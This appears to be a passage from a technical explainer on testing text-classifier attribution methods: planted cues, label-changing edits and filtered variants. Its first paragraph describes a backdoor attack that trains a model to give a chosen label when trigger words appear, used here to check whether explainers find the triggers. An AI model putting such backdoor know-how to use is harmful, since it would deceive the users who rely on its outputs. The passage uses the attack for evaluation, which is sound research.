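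**Planted cues.** The sentiment-dictionary explainer fails a planted-cue test because it has no entry for an invented word like "blicket". Wang and Jia planted cues with a backdoor attack, which trains the model to give a chosen label whenever certain trigger words appear. On long film reviews, EnsembleSHAP's top five words included 89.2% of the trigger words, compared with 49.1% for Shapley values. A good result shows that the explainer can find a strong cue in the backdoored model, but it may still miss weaker evidence in the model people use.

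**Edits that change the correct label.** Replacing "tedious" with "gripping" changes as little text as replacing it with "exasperating", but it should change both the prediction and the attribution. Readers should confirm the new label, as they do for label-preserving variants. If the average cosine similarity is 0.90 after label-preserving edits and 0.88 after label-changing ones, the attribution is almost certainly stable because it hardly responds to anything.

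Scores for the original and edited texts are comparable only if they are for the same label, but many programs explain whichever label the model predicts. Suppose an edit replaces "tedious" with "gripping" and the prediction changes from "negative" to "positive". "Tedious" might score 0.6 towards "negative" and "gripping" 0.6 towards "positive", so the two lists of scores look identical even though the words count towards opposite labels. If both explanations are for "positive", the score correctly changes from −0.6 to 0.6.

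If the prediction stays the same after an edit that changes the correct label, the model is the first thing to suspect. An unchanged attribution may then be accurate, as it would be if the newsgroup classifier still labeled a post as atheism after someone rewrote it to be about Christianity.

The variants that a stability test discards may include some of the best evidence. Replacing the surname in the loan application preserves the correct label but changes the prediction, so the usual filter removes that variant before anyone computes an attribution. If a tester sorted the discarded variants by the word that changed, the surname would be at the top of the list.
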